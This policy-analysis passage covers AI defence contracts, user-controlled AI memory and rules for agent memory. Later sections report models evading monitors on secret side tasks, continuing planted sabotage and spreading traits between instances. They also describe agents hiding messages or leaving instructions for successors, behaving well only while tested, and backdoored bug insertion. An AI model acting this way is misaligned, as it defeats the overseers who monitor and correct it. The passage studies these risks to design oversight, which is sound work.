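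The department's lawyers would normally be the first to judge whether a use is lawful. OpenAI can disagree, but the published terms do not name anyone to settle the disagreement. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it, but does not expect to have to.

Termination would stop further use of OpenAI's models but would not undo the surveillance or make it public. If the evidence were classified, cleared staff could not simply publish it. The people under surveillance would probably never find out, so they would have little chance of suing.

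OpenAI would also have to consider what happened to Anthropic, which feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The appeals ruling makes such a threat more credible. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the same reasoning would cover a cloud company that says it will cut off a government customer for not paying.

On paper, OpenAI has more of the power that Michael's memo warned about than Anthropic did, since it can change its safeguards while the department is using the model. Yet the department accepted this arrangement on the day it moved to blacklist Anthropic. One explanation is that OpenAI had agreed to let the department use its model for all lawful purposes, so officials did not expect its safeguards to interfere. Another is that the department wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public, as Lin found. The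 appeals court rejected that finding in its own case because it saw no causal connection between the criticism and the designation.

### Who should decide what the military may do

The department argues that military decisions belong to elected leaders and the people they appoint. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. If each supplier set its own rules, officers would also have to remember which model they could use for which task.

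Another argument against developer control is practical: an officer should not have to wait for a company's approval while missiles are in the air. Michael testified that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a product that the military depends on.

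These are good reasons for the department to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do. The same reasons are much weaker support for Hegseth's original order, which would have stopped, for example, a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

The department also denied wanting either of the uses that Anthropic banned. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the bans would have restricted it little, though it could still object to letting a supplier impose them.

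Anthropic defends its two bans on different grounds. It argues that Claude is not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. A manufacturer has a strong claim to set this kind of limit, as an aircraft maker does when it sets a maximum load, because it knows how its product fails. That claim will weaken if models become more reliable.

Anthropic argues that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Once an agency can search the records it buys without human readers, it may be able to do most of what Anthropic fears while keeping a promise to obey the law. But Anthropic is making a judgement about what the law should say, and the department's argument about elected government is strongest on that question.

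Hosting is a poor substitute for better law, whichever company provides it. A developer's limits apply only to its own model. The department can turn to another supplier, as Hegseth told Amodei, or run downloaded weights that no developer can monitor. It might also use the Defense Production Act to try to force a company to drop its limits. A law against using purchased data to compile files on Americans would apply no matter which model the department used, and courts could order officials to produce records.

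Legal limits can also fail, since Congress may not act and secret programmes are hard for courts to examine. Safeguards on a developer-hosted model could still help by making crude abuse harder and giving people outside the chain of command a chance to notice it.

### What is public and what remains secret

Because Anthropic sued, outsiders can read much of its negotiation with the department, including emails between Amodei and Michael and the four-page memo that justified the designation. OpenAI has published extracts from its contract and a general description of its safeguards.

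It has not explained whose data centres run the models, whether it keeps the department's requests, what its classifiers are meant to detect, or how often they miss something. It also has not said whether its cleared staff can read or block individual requests. Little is public about what either company's models have done in military operations, or about how the department's lawyers interpret "lawful" in particular cases.

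Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because publishing what triggers a classifier would help people evade it. An independent inspector with security clearance could still test whether OpenAI notices a mock surveillance project that uses artificial data and divides the requests among several staff. The inspector could publish the result without revealing how the classifiers work.

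## Would control shift if users held their own AI memory?

Hegseth could remind Amodei that the department had other suppliers. An ordinary user can't negotiate with an AI developer, but she can also leave for a competitor, and a company that might lose her has a reason to treat her well. She has less leverage if leaving means losing everything her assistant has learned about her. Several researchers and companies therefore want users to keep their own memory and lend parts of it to whichever assistant they choose.

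### How memory makes an assistant harder to leave

Lock-in means that customers stay with a service they would otherwise leave, because they would lose too much by switching. Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, argues that AI memory is the most powerful source of lock-in so far. Leaving older software meant losing some set-up time and perhaps a few features, but people who leave an assistant with a long memory also lose its record of their goals and habits, a loss that Brcic says can feel like "a cognitive amputation".

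He calls the process "Network Effect 2.0". In an ordinary network effect, a product such as the telephone becomes more useful as more people own one. An assistant becomes more useful as it learns more about one person, so that person uses it more and tells it more. Brcic suggests that the assistant's value may grow much faster than the number of memories, because it can combine them. With n memories, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more. Going from 10 memories to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190, and the number of groups from about 1,000 to more than a million.

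Most of these combinations are worthless, though. The bookkeeper's asthma matters to her running plan, but the assistant learns nothing more by combining it with her favourite font. The first few facts about her may also be the most useful, in which case a new assistant would catch up quickly. Brcic acknowledges that researchers still have to measure how value grows with memory.

The evidence that memory already keeps people from switching is mostly indirect. Brcic reports that for complex tasks he preferred the assistant he had more history with. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* tells customers that they have "spent months teaching another AI how you work", so the company evidently thinks that losing this context deters people from switching. But in *We Need to Control Personal AI Data* (August 2025), Riley saw no significant lock-in, though he expected switching without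 one's data to become less appealing. Riley runs the Data Transfer Initiative, which helps people move data between services. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* points out that chatbots work perfectly well without memory.

Many people may lose little by switching assistants. Suppose memory saves the bookkeeper 20 minutes a week, and a new assistant would take 12 weeks to learn as much, improving at a steady rate. She would lose about 20 × 12 / 2 = 120 minutes by switching. If she could import three-quarters of the memory, and the new assistant took 12 weeks to learn the rest, she would lose only 30 minutes. Losing two hours might keep her from switching to a slightly better assistant, but not to a much better one. The calculation leaves out emotional attachment, which Brcic counts as part of the lock-in. He proposes measuring attachment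 directly, along with lost productivity and user retention with and without memory.

### What the import tools leave behind

Anthropic and Google both let users import memories from a rival assistant. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the user pastes a prepared prompt into her old assistant, then pastes the answer into Claude, which saves the main points as separate entries. To move her memories out of Claude, she can copy them from the settings page or ask Claude to write them out word for word. Gemini's tool works in much the same way, but it also accepts complete chat histories in files of up to 5 GB, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Android Authority notes that Gemini doesn't connect directly to the other services, so users must export and upload their data by hand.

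Users who switch assistants may have to ask the old one to describe its own memory, because an ordinary data export may not be enough. ChatGPT users can download their chats, but the download does not include memory as a clean, transferable file, according to TechCabal's *4 easy steps to move your ChatGPT memory to Claude*. Anthropic's prompt tells the old assistant to list every entry and confirm whether the list is complete, but a model can get this wrong. When a reporter tried Gemini's tool for TechRadar's *Sum up what you know about me*, ChatGPT produced an "almost worryingly thorough list". Even a long list can have gaps, though. Jarin and colleagues had to ask detailed questions to draw out many of the facts that assistants had stored.

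A list can't transfer everything that made the old assistant useful. The user has to upload her files and reconnect apps such as Gmail herself. An inferred profile moves only as far as the old assistant can put it into words. A profile stored as a long string of numbers stays behind, as does anything the old assistant's company learned by comparing her with other users. Claude may also drop imported personal details unrelated to work, because Anthropic designed its memory mainly for work. Anthropic still calls the import feature experimental.

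The copied list also doesn't show which entries the user stated and which the assistant guessed. Anthropic's prompt calls for the date and content of each memory but not its source. ChatGPT's guess that one user liked Nirvana, for example, would look the same after an import as something the user had typed.

Importing memory doesn't remove it from the old service. MemoryPlugin, which sells a memory service that works with several assistants, describes its import from ChatGPT as "a copy, not a move". So if someone moves to Gemini because she distrusts her old provider, both companies will hold her chats until she deletes the originals. Google also uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training models.

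### How the Human Context Protocol would work

*The Future of Personal AI* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes a more ambitious arrangement in which the user governs a single memory store that many assistants can consult. The proposed Human Context Protocol (HCP) would set the rules for how assistants consult the store. Ideally, the store and the software that manages it would sit on the user's own device or on a server she controls. HAI held a workshop on this arrangement in March 2026 with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud business.

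Suppose the bookkeeper wants a new travel assistant to plan a walking holiday:

1. She tells the memory software that she has asthma. It saves a readable entry with the date, category, source and a confidence level, and marks the entry as something she stated.
2. She lets the travel assistant read her travel preferences and exercise limits until the end of August. A permission service gives the assistant a token, a digital pass that carries those limits.
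3. The assistant asks the store for anything relevant to a week's walking in Wales.
4. The permission service checks the token. It would refuse a request about her finances.
5. A program called the context router picks out the relevant entries and removes details the task doesn't need. The assistant might learn that she needs gentle routes, but not which medicine she takes.
6. A log records which assistant read which entries, and when. Software can add to this log but not rewrite it.
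7. After the holiday, the assistant submits a new entry, "Prefers coastal paths". The software marks it as an inference, which she can see and correct.
8. She withdraws the permission, and the assistant's next request fails.

Earlier projects with similar aims did not catch on. "Pods", for example, gave people a personal online store with permissions they could withdraw, but users often had to run the storage themselves, and few applications worked with it. Stanford HAI thinks language models make the idea more practical, because people can state and correct their preferences in ordinary sentences. Agents that work across many applications also have more use for a common store.

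HCP is still at an early stage. *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) presents a working prototype, and Loyal Agents, a joint project of Stanford and Consumer Reports, lists an open-source demonstration. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol*, the server lets an assistant learn what kinds of preferences the store contains, search them and update them. A reference implementation, a standard version that other developers could build on, is still a stated aim of the lab. The workshop report describes a pupil moving her maths record to a new learning app and a family moving a vaccination record to a new clinic, but these examples illustrate the design and are not trials.

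HCP would also need cooperation from companies that may not want to give it. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) argue in *Protocols and Power* that open protocols can give AI tools a user's full context only if platforms such as Gmail and Slack guarantee access to data the user owns and AI applications expose the conversation history and memory they hold. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the companies with the most context benefit most from keeping it to themselves.

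### Who could keep the store

The user could run a personal data store herself, appoint a trustee to manage it, or pay a commercial memory provider.

| | Personal store | Trustee | Commercial provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the memory is | On the user's own machine | With a person or organisation that has a duty to act for her | On the company's servers, in most cases |
| Who decides on requests | The user | The trustee, within her instructions | The user, through settings the company designs |
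| Main advantage | Nobody else needs to hold a copy | Someone with time and expertise can refuse bad requests | It takes little work to set up |
| Main risk | She may lose the data or fail to secure it | The trustee may be careless or disloyal | The company may change its terms, fail or be sold |

Glama's *USRCP* describes a small open-source personal store, an encrypted database on the user's computer that Claude, Cursor and other tools can read and write. The user holds the key, so there may be nobody who can restore her access if she forgets her passphrase.

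A trustee would owe the user a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put her interests ahead of its own. A trustee acting for a million people could also bargain with a developer in a way that none of them could alone. An AI agent could in principle do some of this work, but according to Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026), legal scholars are still asking whether agents owe fiduciary duties to the people they serve. Until that is settled, a trustee's duty would have to rest on a contract or on existing law about human trustees. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* points out that privacy rules built around separate apps are no longer enough for agents that carry memory between them.

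Commercial providers already offer to act as intermediaries. In *Three Agents, One Personal Context*, for example, DataPal promises to hold people's preferences and purchase records under those people's control and on their terms. But customers could become locked in to a memory provider as easily as to an assistant. Brcic recalls the bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, which raised fears that its customers' genetic data would go to the highest bidder. A company that held people's AI memories could also go bankrupt, raising the same fears about their data.

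### What people have a legal right to take with them

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people a right to data portability. They can obtain the personal data they have "provided" to a company in a structured, machine-readable format and pass it to another company, or ask the first company to send it directly where technically feasible. The right applies only if the company processes the data automatically and relies on the person's consent or a contract with them, rather than on another legal ground such as its own legitimate interests.

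In 2017 guidelines, European data protection regulators read "provided" broadly enough to include records of what a person did, such as a search history, but not conclusions the company drew from them. Riley proposes a wider rule for AI services that would also cover the assistant's replies and personal data the service uses to customise its behaviour. The table shows how both rules apply to the bookkeeper's chatbot.

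| Information | Article 20, as regulators read it | Riley's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| "I have asthma", which she typed | Covered | Covered |
| The times at which she uses the chatbot | Covered | Covered |
| The chatbot's replies to her | Unclear | Covered |
| "Worries about her health", which the software inferred | Not covered | Probably covered, if the chatbot uses it |
| Patterns from data combined with other users' | Not covered | Not covered |

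Her right of access may still get her a copy of the inference, though not necessarily in a form that another assistant can load. Companies can reasonably argue that they did the work of making these inferences and that a rival shouldn't get them for free. But an inference about her health affects how the assistant treats her, whoever made it. If companies have to transfer inferences, they should label them as inferences, because otherwise the next service could rely on a wrong guess about her.

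The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. They must give users, and other companies the users authorise, free, continuous and real-time access to the data the users provide or generate. A personal store could use this access to stay up to date without repeated exports. But the duty applies only to the particular services that the European Commission has designated, so a chatbot isn't covered merely because its owner also runs a designated search engine. The Commission can designate virtual assistants, but its first designations, in 2023, included none.

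A legal right to data portability also doesn't guarantee a convenient way to move data. In spring 2026, Google did not offer its import feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, where people have the GDPR's portability right or a close equivalent.

Data-sharing rules written for social media can easily miss AI assistants, as one US state law shows. Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), whose main duties took effect in July 2026, requires social media companies to let users share their data with other services through an open interface. It defines social media by features such as visible profiles and posts by account holders, so it doesn't cover private chatbots. Companies don't have to share inferences they have made about users. From July 2027, an amendment will make clear that they don't have to accept data from other services either, so a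 user could have a right to export her data but find no service that will accept it.

General privacy laws cover more AI services. The Utah Legislature has also given consumers a right, not limited to social media, to send their data to another company. Its *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required companion chatbot operators to comply with the state's privacy law. Ungovr reports that the bill passed the House 68 to 1 but did not clear the Senate. California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a consumer's profile, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that companies must disclose such inferences on request. For companies that meet its size thresholds, the California law therefore covers these inferences in AI memory, which Article 20 leaves out.

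### What could still go wrong

Withdrawing permission stops an assistant's future requests, but the assistant may already have saved what it read. The bookkeeper could learn from the HCP log that the travel assistant read about her asthma in June, but not what its developer did with the information in July. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes prototypes that attach a user's privacy preferences to the messages agents exchange. The bookkeeper can check that an agent follows these preferences if it works only on her machine, but if it runs on a company's servers, she has to trust that the company deleted the session.

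HCP is designed to reduce this risk by sending as little as possible. Contracts could forbid assistant providers to keep what they receive, and attested servers like Apple's could make compliance easier to check.

A single store is also a valuable target. Suppose the bookkeeper's information is spread equally among ten services, each with an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year. The chance that at least one leaks that year is about 18%, but each leak exposes only a tenth of the information. A single store with the same 2% risk would leak less often, but a breach would expose everything at once, including combinations such as her debts and her health.

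If people kept their AI memory encrypted on their own devices, a thief would have to break into each device separately instead of stealing millions of profiles from one company, and a court could not obtain 20 million people's memories with one order. But most people protect their devices less well than a large company protects its servers, and an intruder could also get in through any assistant with permission to read the memory.

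Many users would probably grant broad permissions out of habit. In one scenario from *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, the platform's default settings counted as consent, and four of an agent's six actions went ahead without the user's approval. Once she had set her preferences, the agent had to ask before doing anything she had not explicitly allowed. This is manageable for six actions, but five assistants each asking ten times a day would send her 50 daily requests, and she might soon approve them without reading them. An assistant's developer could also refuse to serve anyone who didn't grant full access.

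Users would get fewer requests for access to their memory if they could grant permissions by category that expire automatically. A trustee could also answer routine requests for them, and a preview could show them what an assistant was about to receive. The Stanford workshop left open whether the default permission should cover a subject, a purpose, a role or a single session.

Portable memory could carry a fault from one developer's model to another's. If the heating firm moved its notes to a new assistant, they would include the lesson that threats of court action work on customers who are short of money. Even a stronger model might follow that lesson, as some did in Das's experiment. The new developer could not fix the problem by resetting its own system, because the note would still be in the firm's store. Labels showing where each entry came from would help, as long as someone reviewed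 the entries before the move.

Even a perfect memory store would give the bookkeeper control of her assistant's memory but not of its model. The developer could train the model to favour its advertisers' products, and her own notes would help the model choose which ones to suggest. If she could easily move her memory to another assistant, the developer would have some reason to behave well, provided she could recognise biased advice and had a better assistant to switch to.

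### The case against restricting personalisation

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, worries that rules against these dangers would make assistants less useful. ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* argues that software that remembers people gives them practical freedom, because they face more information and options than they can sort through. A worker who has to explain her projects to an assistant every morning has less time to work on them. ITIF therefore wants governments to "regulate harmful outcomes, not memory, learning, or personalization itself".

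ITIF supports this with the history of earlier technologies. In the 2000s, campaigners called the radio tags in shop goods "spy chips" and warned of mass surveillance, but the tags were mostly used for purposes such as stock control, toll payments and hotel keys. ITIF also cites studies that found that venture capital investment in European technology start-ups fell after the GDPR took effect, and that large platforms gained an advantage because they could afford to comply. It adds that companies have delayed some AI features in Europe because of legal uncertainty. Google's import tool is unavailable there, which would fit that account, though Google gives no reason in its instructions.

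ITIF's argument about permission requests is persuasive, since people who face too many of them stop reading. Its historical evidence is weaker. The worst uses of radio tags did not spread, but protests and the threat of regulation may have discouraged them, so this doesn't show that the warnings were mistaken. A rule about outcomes also works only if someone can see the harm. Lock-in is particularly hard to see, because a customer who stays because she can't easily leave looks the same in a company's figures as one who is satisfied.

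ITIF agrees with many of the people it criticises that users should be able to move their profiles between services. It wants governments to encourage services to allow this, so that nobody is stuck with one company. Brcic would make it compulsory, but he warns that companies might respond by withdrawing from small countries, so those countries would need to act together. A duty to export saved memories and chats in a standard format would probably take the large developers little work, since their assistants can already write out a user's memories on request. It would also avoid the constant permission requests that ITIF objects to.

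## Can these design choices be governed as safety policy?

A rule requiring companies to let users export their saved memories would be fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector could open an account, export the file and read it. Most other safeguards for memory and hosting are harder to turn into rules. For example, if a law only told companies to keep their agents' memories safe, neither the companies nor the inspectors would know what it required.

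A workable rule has to pass five tests:

1. Lawmakers can specify the feature they want to regulate, so that a company knows whether its system has it.
2. Someone outside the company can check whether it complies.
3. Neither the company nor its AI system can easily evade the rule.
4. The cost is bearable, counting the useful work that the system can no longer do.
5. The rule reduces a risk that its supporters have stated.

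A rule can do well on the first two tests and still fail the last. A one-megabyte limit on each memory file would be clear and easy to check, but it would still allow the heating assistant's note about threatening customers with court action, which is only 91 characters long.

### Six measures and a compute threshold

The table applies the tests to six measures and, for comparison, to thresholds on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The answers are judgements, and a better design could improve some of them.

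| Measure | Can lawmakers specify it? | Can outsiders check it? | Is it hard to evade? | Is the cost bearable? | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable memory | Yes for text, less easily for other forms | Yes, if they can open the store | Partly; an agent can hide a message in ordinary text | Yes, while most memory is text | Bad notes that nobody notices |
| Limits on shared memory | Yes, as a maximum number of sessions per store | Only for official stores | No; any shared file can serve as memory | Depends on how much agents learn from each other | One note misdirecting a huge number of sessions |
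| Resets | Yes, as a maximum age | Yes, by testing the agent afterwards | Partly; notes may survive elsewhere | Depends on how fast the agent relearns | Goals that build up over months |
| Restricted access to aggregated user data | Yes, as a list of who may search what | Only with logs that insiders can't rewrite | Partly; senior managers may approve their own requests | Yes, though investigations of abuse slow down | Spying on people and groups |
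| Hosting conditions | Yes | Yes, through inspection or attestation | No, once someone else has the weights | Not for customers who need independence | Misuse that the host can see and stop |
| Outside custody or audit | Only if the rule lists what the outsider can open | Yes | Partly; a company may choose a friendly auditor | Usually, but it exposes secrets | False claims by the company |
| Training compute threshold | Yes, as a number | Yes, from hardware and training records | Partly; a developer can stay just below it | Yes; it exempts small developers | Powerful models that escape scrutiny |

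Compute thresholds do best on the first two tests. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is powerful enough for its stricter rules if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the operations needed is 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵, so its developer would know before training began that the rules would apply.

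But that number stays the same however people use the model. Shao's coding agent became much less likely to refuse harmful requests once it had its notes, without any further training. A threshold is therefore better for choosing which developers to regulate than for deciding what they must do after release. Lawmakers could combine the two by applying memory rules only to developers above the threshold, which would exempt the heating firm.

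Limits on shared memory may achieve less than their supporters expect. In the earlier example, an agent handled five million sessions a day and drew six entries per session from a store of one million, so the average entry reached 30 sessions a day. If a regulator made the company split the store into 500 equal parts, each part would have 2,000 entries and serve 10,000 sessions a day, and the average entry would still reach 30 sessions a day (6 × 10,000 / 2,000).

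The split would help with the unusual note that looks relevant to almost every request. Such a note could reach five million sessions a day before the split and at most 10,000 after it. These notes could do the most damage, which is a good reason to have a limit, but a limit would do little about ordinary notes.

Readable memory is the easiest of the six to specify badly. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that experience can persist in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as well as in text or changed weights. Activations are hard to inspect or edit one fact at a time, even when saved to disk, and they work only with the model that produced them.

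A rule that covered only "memory files" would leave a loophole. Developers have a legitimate reason to save activations, because a model can then reuse them instead of processing the same long document again. But a developer could also let an agent carry months of experience forward in saved activations and call them a cache. A better rule would define memory by its effect on later sessions, wherever the system stores it.

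### What the companies' own safety documents cover

In August 2025, Mallen wrote for Redwood Research that, to his knowledge, no leading AI company had mentioned addressing the spread of values through memory in its safety policies or research. Anthropic has since done so. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* compares what five companies published about particular models.

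| Company | Document | Loss of control | Spread of bad goals after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos risk report | Assessed | Discussed |
| Meta | Muse Spark safety report | Assessed | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 system card | Relevant evidence, but no substantive analysis | Not discussed |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 system card | No substantive analysis | Not discussed, though a separate paper acknowledges "goal drift" |
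| xAI | Grok 4.1 model card | No substantive analysis | Not discussed |

These documents describe particular models, and OpenAI, for one, has released a more capable model since.

Anthropic was not very worried about Mythos Preview, mainly because the model could not plan and hide a long campaign well enough to avoid notice. Anthropic had tested the model on secret side tasks. When researchers told it to act only if it was confident of success, it attempted just one task under their best prompt and escaped detection in about 35% of its attempts at that task. Anthropic concluded with moderate confidence that its monitoring would catch the actions that most of its risk scenarios require.

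Redwood Research largely agrees but expects this reason to stop holding soon, as models improve. It also criticises Anthropic for leaving the analysis out of its overall risk assessment, which treats the model's motives on the first day as representative of the whole deployment. It wants Anthropic to list the spread of misalignment as a separate risk and to assess whether the model's motives remain stable.

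A company could also argue that its earlier models had no such problem. Redwood considers this argument weak, partly because new models are more capable and partly because something similar has happened with xAI's chatbot Grok. For a time, Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, which Redwood attributes to a trait that spread between instances through the internet. The episode is some evidence that a manner of speaking can spread this way, but weaker evidence that a plan can.

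In a test described in Anthropic's report, an outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview an AI research task in which the previous steps already included small acts of sabotage. The model was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, to actively continue the sabotage. Anthropic points out that the history was artificial, but the finding is relevant to persistent memory because agents that have it regularly start work from a record of what earlier instances did.

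The report also explains why audits before release might miss such behaviour. Auditors are more likely to find misalignment that appears in most situations than misalignment that appears only in rare ones. Anthropic considers the rare kind less dangerous, because a model with it can't easily coordinate across sessions unless it can exert "significant control over the inputs seen in future contexts". An agent that writes its own memory has some control over those inputs.

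Company-wide policies are more general than reports on single models. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns misaligned AI that could sabotage important work, especially inside AI companies. The recommended safeguards include restricted access, code review and monitoring, but they don't mention memory. Anthropic also promises a risk report every three to six months, which must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

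A safety policy can protect against the spread of bad goals without mentioning that risk. Mallen points out that a developer able to contain an AI that is hostile from the start could also contain one that turns hostile later. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour, which could catch an agent leaving instructions for its successors in shared code. Such protection depends on monitoring that works as well in the sixth month of a deployment as in the first, which is why Redwood wants the risk of spread assessed explicitly.

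### A list of what an AI should forget

Another approach is to decide in advance which kinds of information an assistant may keep. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, asked 146 adults in the United States about things they had told an AI and later wanted it to forget. The 179 cases they collected fell into 15 categories, including some familiar from privacy law, such as health and money, and some less so, such as negative self-image and tense friendships.

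They then built FENCE, a program that applies a user's choices to every new conversation. All 15 categories are protected at first, and the user can switch off any she doesn't need. If a message falls into a protected category, the assistant can use the conversation to answer her, but the software keeps the whole conversation out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours by default. She can override this for a single chat. With the health category protected, the bookkeeper would get a running plan in March that allowed for her asthma, but the assistant would not suggest packing an inhaler in June.

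In a test with 15 people, 12 found FENCE's memory easier to understand than a version with ordinary controls. With the ordinary controls, only three found the memory settings without help, while seven asked the AI to forget. People trusted FENCE more, but it did not clearly reduce mental effort. The test lasted an hour, so it doesn't show whether people would keep the protection on if they had to repeat themselves for a month.

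The categories are clear enough for software to apply them fairly well. On 1,300 test messages, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 94% of the matches that most of the researchers had agreed on, but about a third of the matches it reported were wrong. Some of these mistakes would be harmless, because they add a second category to a chat that FENCE already excludes. Others would make the assistant forget an ordinary conversation. One participant noted that long chats can contain months of unrelated material, which the user would lose along with the sensitive part.

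Xu and colleagues designed FENCE to protect people from what the assistant remembers, and they exclude staff access, model training and security breaches from its scope. It also doesn't guard against changing goals. The notes that made Shao's agent less likely to refuse harmful requests were about software repairs, so none of FENCE's 15 categories would have applied.

A safety version would need its own categories of forbidden memories. Instructions to later instances about avoiding monitoring would be a sensible category, since an honest agent rarely has a reason to save them. Forbidding lessons about when to refuse would be much harder, because some of those lessons are correct. A short list of forbidden memories could stop some blatant cases, but it would miss notes whose effects nobody foresaw.

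### A duty to show people the memory

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, propose regulating what users see and can do on screen. They studied 22 agent systems and identified six features that a law could require, including memory that users can inspect and edit. Several countries already have a similar rule for marketing emails, which must include an unsubscribe button. Such rules also change the underlying system, because a company has to build the software that makes the button work.

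They want the controls to be easy to find, and suggest a rule about how many clicks it takes to reach them. People in Xu's study had trouble with the ordinary settings, which supports this.

Many companies already let users edit memories because customers like it. Feng and colleagues advise regulators to start with features that companies have the least reason to offer. By that standard, ensuring that a memory page is complete is a higher priority than requiring companies to have one. In Jarin's audit, ChatGPT's settings showed only about half of the planted facts that ChatGPT had stored. A short, tidy page can satisfy most customers, so companies have little commercial reason to show the rest.

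An inspector could check completeness by repeating Jarin's audit on new accounts. She could also correct a fact on the page and see whether later answers change. Feng and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes and independent groups such as METR develop such tests.

This duty would help users more than it would help the people their agents deal with. The bookkeeper could open the memory page, find the note about court action and keep it because it gets invoices paid, while the customers receiving the threats would have no access to the agent's memory.

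### What a restriction would cost

Many memory tests measure only whether an agent can recall a fact, which doesn't show how much worse it would work without its memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes comparing an agent that has kept its memory with a matching one whose memory someone has reset:

ΔPₜ = performance with memory − performance after a reset

Here t is how much experience the agent has had. If ΔPₜ is close to zero, a reset costs little.

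The available results suggest that a complete ban on persistent memory would make AI systems worse at some tasks. In *MemRL* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave a model with fixed weights a memory that learned from feedback which entries had been useful. On all four benchmarks, it outperformed the same model with ordinary retrieval or no memory.

Milder restrictions can reduce performance much less. In Chen's experiments, storing only key personal facts instead of whole messages lowered recall by about five percentage points, while retrieving one entry instead of six lowered it by 20. A regulator could therefore harm performance more by limiting how much an agent may look up than by limiting what it may store. These figures come from a small model answering questions about old chats, so they are a poor guide to how such limits would affect an agent that writes software.

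The cost of resets depends mostly on how fast the agent relearns. Suppose its advantage from memory grows steadily to a maximum of G over L days, and the company resets it every R days. On average it keeps:

- G × (1 − L/2R), if it finishes relearning before the next reset
- G × R/2L, if it doesn't

With monthly resets, an agent that relearns in 10 days keeps about 83% of the advantage of persistent memory, while one that needs 60 days keeps 25%. Requiring monthly resets for every agent would barely affect an assistant that follows up on unpaid invoices, but it could make one that maintains a huge program nearly useless. Letting a person carry approved notes across the reset would reduce the loss, but someone would have to read the notes before approving them.

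### Who could check

Anthropic describes its arrangements for outside review in more detail than most of these proposals do. It must have an outside organisation review a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. The organisation can't have a financial stake in Anthropic. It receives a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks it to publish its comments within 30 days.

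The reviewer can also ask follow-up questions, but the policy does not promise her access to memory stores or logs. Without that access, she could judge whether the report's reasoning is sound but might miss a false statement about what agents had saved.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review. It had not yet done so, according to The Next Web's article on the August 2026 risk report, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

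About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This check would work well for a rule like "delete shared memory every 30 days", which the company either followed or did not, but badly for one like "remove dangerous notes", because the company could hold every required meeting and still miss the note about court action.

An evaluator who works inside the company could see more. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. To check memory rules, such evaluators would need to be free to read memory stores and logs without asking first, run their own tests and publish what they found. Without these powers, an embedded evaluator might learn less than an outsider with a few test accounts.

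A useful test would check for memory that the company has not declared. The evaluator has the company reset an agent that has worked for a month, then compares it with a new copy. If both have the same weights and software, they should behave alike, so any difference would suggest that something survived the reset.

The evaluator would need to send each copy about 280 harmful requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 95%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall as large as the one in Shao's experiment would take fewer than 20 requests per copy. The test would probably miss a note that affects behaviour only in rare situations, and an agent that recognised the test might behave well until it was over.

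Evaluators can practise on models with known faults. Anthropic trained one to add bugs to code only after it had worked in several sessions with the same memory file, so that a single-session test would find nothing wrong. A regulator could require auditors to try to find the fault in a model like this before they audit real ones.

### Where the measures conflict

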